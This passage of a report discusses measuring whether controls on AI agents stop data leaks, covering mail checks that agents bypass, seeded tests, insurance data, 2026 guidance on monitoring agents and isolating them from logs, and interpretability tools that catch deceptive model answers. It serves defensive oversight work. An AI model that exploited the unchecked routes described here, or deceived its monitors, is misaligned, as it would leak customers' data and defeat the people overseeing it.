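- **Impact** (what security means for the organization's goals): the cost of leaks and of legitimate work that the check blocked.

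Schroeder and colleagues expect organizations to start with measures of implementation and then add the other types. A company that measures only implementation can report steady progress without finding out whether its controls work. The guide also recommends writing down each measure's formula, scope, target and data source and, where possible, having someone other than the information's owner collect the data. It warns against adopting every available number.

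Some companies automate the work with continuous control monitoring, in which software repeatedly checks that a control is running normally. If the mail check usually handles about 1,000 messages a day and the number drops to 400, some mail may be bypassing the check. But if that mail bypassed it from the start, the software will treat the low number as normal. Sending a test message every hour avoids this problem, but only on the routes tested.

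Attack simulation software runs harmless versions of known attacks against a customer's own systems. Its results measure protection more directly than survey answers do. But the tests cover only the attacks in the vendor's collection and the systems where the customer runs the software, so a good score may be weak evidence that an unlisted agent is protected.

Insurance claims offer another way to check what companies say about their controls. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compared clients' answers to a self-assessment questionnaire with cyber incidents they reported between November 2020 and November 2021. Marsh, an insurance broker, used its own questionnaire rather than an insurer's. For each control, it divided the incident rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it. A result of 2 would mean companies without the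 control had incidents twice as often.

The highest ratio, 5.58, was for software that automatically enforces secure settings. However, 96% of companies said they had it, so the comparison depends on the other 4%. In a survey of 1,000 companies where 3% of those with the software had an incident, a ratio of 5.58 would mean about seven incidents among the 40 companies without it. Three fewer incidents in that group would lower the ratio to 3.3.

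Marsh also considered each control separately, although companies with one control tend to have others. Companies that sent their staff simulated phishing emails at least once a year had a favorable ratio of 1.76. But in the randomized experiment at UC San Diego Health, training employees who clicked on such emails barely helped. The results may differ because companies that run phishing simulations are more careful in general, though the two studies also tested somewhat different things.

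The results for multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, show why coverage matters. Companies that required it for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, which taken literally means they had slightly more incidents than companies that didn't. Companies that also required it for remote access and for their most sensitive data had a ratio of 1.44. But the questionnaire measured coverage crudely. For example, Marsh counted any answer of at least 75% to one question about managing devices as a "yes", so a company with a quarter of its devices unprotected got the same score as one that protected them all.

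Materials from the NAIC (2024), the association of US insurance regulators, list studies similar to Marsh's, some of which scanned companies' systems from outside instead of relying on the companies' answers. An insurer could run such a study for AI agents by recording measured coverage when it sells an insurance policy and comparing that coverage with later claims.

### What guidance in 2026 asks for

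Guidance published in 2026 more often recommends than requires collecting evidence from agents in operation. The guide to agents by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. It also advises isolating agents so they can't write to the logs. In July, the directorate again recommended logging and regular adversarial testing (ASD, 2026). Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* describes advice that Australian government bodies keep auditable records of decisions and monitor agents' tools and authorizations.

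In the United States, NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, which had "AI" in its title until an executive order changed the government's terminology, lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed uses. As of late October, only the overlay for predictive AI had even an outline for comment, so companies can't yet use the project as a standard for agents.

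The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, as Shaw notes in the study of missing records. That makes measurement easier, but a company can record every event without ever testing whether it would block a forbidden one.

Companies that already block actions at runtime can get much of this evidence as a by-product. *Auditable Agents* (2026) points out that a runtime check can produce a signed record of every action it evaluates, whether allowed or blocked. Companies still need to compare those records with an outside source to find actions that never reached the check.

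### Gaming, blind spots, privacy and cost

One objection to these measurements is that people will manipulate them. If the mail team's bonus depends on the share of seeded violations blocked, the team could teach the check to recognize the fictitious customers, or make it so strict that it blocks half of all legitimate mail. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target.

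The company can make the tests harder to manipulate by having someone outside the team design them, changing them regularly and not announcing them. Reporting mistaken blocks alongside correct ones means a team can't improve its results by blocking too much. It also helps not to tie bonuses to the results, though managers will still want to look good. These steps don't eliminate gaming, but a policy document is even easier to game because people can write one without changing how anything works.

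A perfect test score also can't rule out failures that nobody has imagined. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current tests of agents may be sensitive to small changes in wording and may only partly reflect real conditions. These limits are a good reason to give more weight to tests of the mail check than to tests of the agent's behavior.

Testing a model from the outside may never be enough to answer questions about the model itself. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which tools that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. A company that rents its model from a supplier can't use these tools because it doesn't have access to the model's internal activity. It can still limit what the agent can reach, and it should describe its results as protection only against the violations it tested.

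Detailed logs of an agent's work create a privacy risk because they contain customers' data and reveal what employees do all day, and a central store of them could leak. But most of the measurements don't need the content of messages. To calculate coverage, the company needs only the agent's identity, the time, the tool, the recipient's organization and the check's decision. Seeded tests use fictitious customers. Investigating a real leak does require content, so the company might keep it for a few weeks and let only a few people open it.

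Small firms can do some of this too. A firm with five agents can probably list them without statistics, and removing an agent's permission to send outside mail has almost no downside if the agent doesn't need it. Running thirty different test messages at five minutes each takes two and a half hours. If the check blocks them all, the firm can put the failure rate for such messages below about 10%. That is a much weaker result than the 1% from 300 tests, but it still gives the firm much better evidence of protection than an untested policy does.

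Suppliers could also do the technical analysis once for all their customers. Toyoda and colleagues suggest that developers of controls use kernel records to measure which routes their products inspect, and publish the results. A small firm would still have to test its own settings.

### A one-page report for the board

The board needs only the measurements that show where protection is lost and whether managers expected the loss. The following report uses the example company's figures and the predictions its managers recorded before the tests.

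| Measure | Managers' prediction | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the inventory | 95% | 70% (126 of about 180) | Network and credential records |
| Listed agents' mail that goes through the check | 100% | 60% | Mail server records |
| Seeded violations the check blocked | 95% | 90% (270 of 300) | Unannounced tests |
| **All violations stopped (estimate)** | **90%** | **38%** | The three rows above |
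| Violations missed by the check that staff found within a day | 80% | 30% (9 of 30) | The same tests |
| Time to stop an agent | 5 minutes | 4 minutes | Drill |
| Legitimate emails blocked | 1% | 2% | Replay of recorded work |

Most of the 52-point overestimate comes from mail that never reaches the check. Managers were nearly right about the check itself and slightly underestimated how fast they could stop an agent.

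Below the table, the report should state how uncertain the main result is. If the company has 300 agents instead of 180, as in the laptop example, the inventory contains only 42% of them and the share of violations stopped falls to 23%. The estimate also assumes that listed and unlisted agents are equally likely to break the rule.

The report should end by listing what nobody tested, such as shared folders, and asking the board to make a decision. For example, the board could assign a named manager to connect 90% of listed agents' mail to the check by the end of the next quarter, and refuse to approve new agents until that happens. Without such a consequence, the report could become another document that reassures people just because it exists.

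### Testing whether measurement reduces incidents

Measuring whether a policy works takes time that a company could use to fix known problems, so it is worth finding out whether measurement prevents harm. Comparing companies that measure with those that don't would not answer this, because careful companies are more likely to measure, and companies that look harder for incidents report more of them.

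A randomized trial could avoid both problems. An insurer might recruit 200 companies that use agents and randomly assign half to receive quarterly tests and the one-page report. The other half would receive the same service a year later. Outside testers would run the same seeded violations at all 200 companies at the beginning and end of the year, and the comparison group would not see its results until the trial was over.

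The main outcome would be the share of seeded violations that each company stopped. If this share varied between companies with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, about 100 companies per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 10 points. The year-end testers would need new cases, so that companies couldn't succeed merely by preparing for the quarterly tests.

Showing a reduction in actual leaks would take a much larger trial. If 10% of companies have a serious leak each year and measurement halves that rate, the researchers would need about 435 companies per group for the same chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to detect leaks equally well in both groups. They could do this by planting fictitious customers in every company's database, each with an email address that only the researchers monitor. A message to one of those addresses from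 an unknown sender would reveal a leak even if the company hadn't noticed it.

If the first tests revealed a serious danger to real customers at a company in the comparison group, the testers would be ethically obliged to warn the company, which would then probably fix the fault. The researchers should still count the company in its original group. This would make measurement look somewhat less useful than it is, but removing the company would make the two groups no longer comparable.
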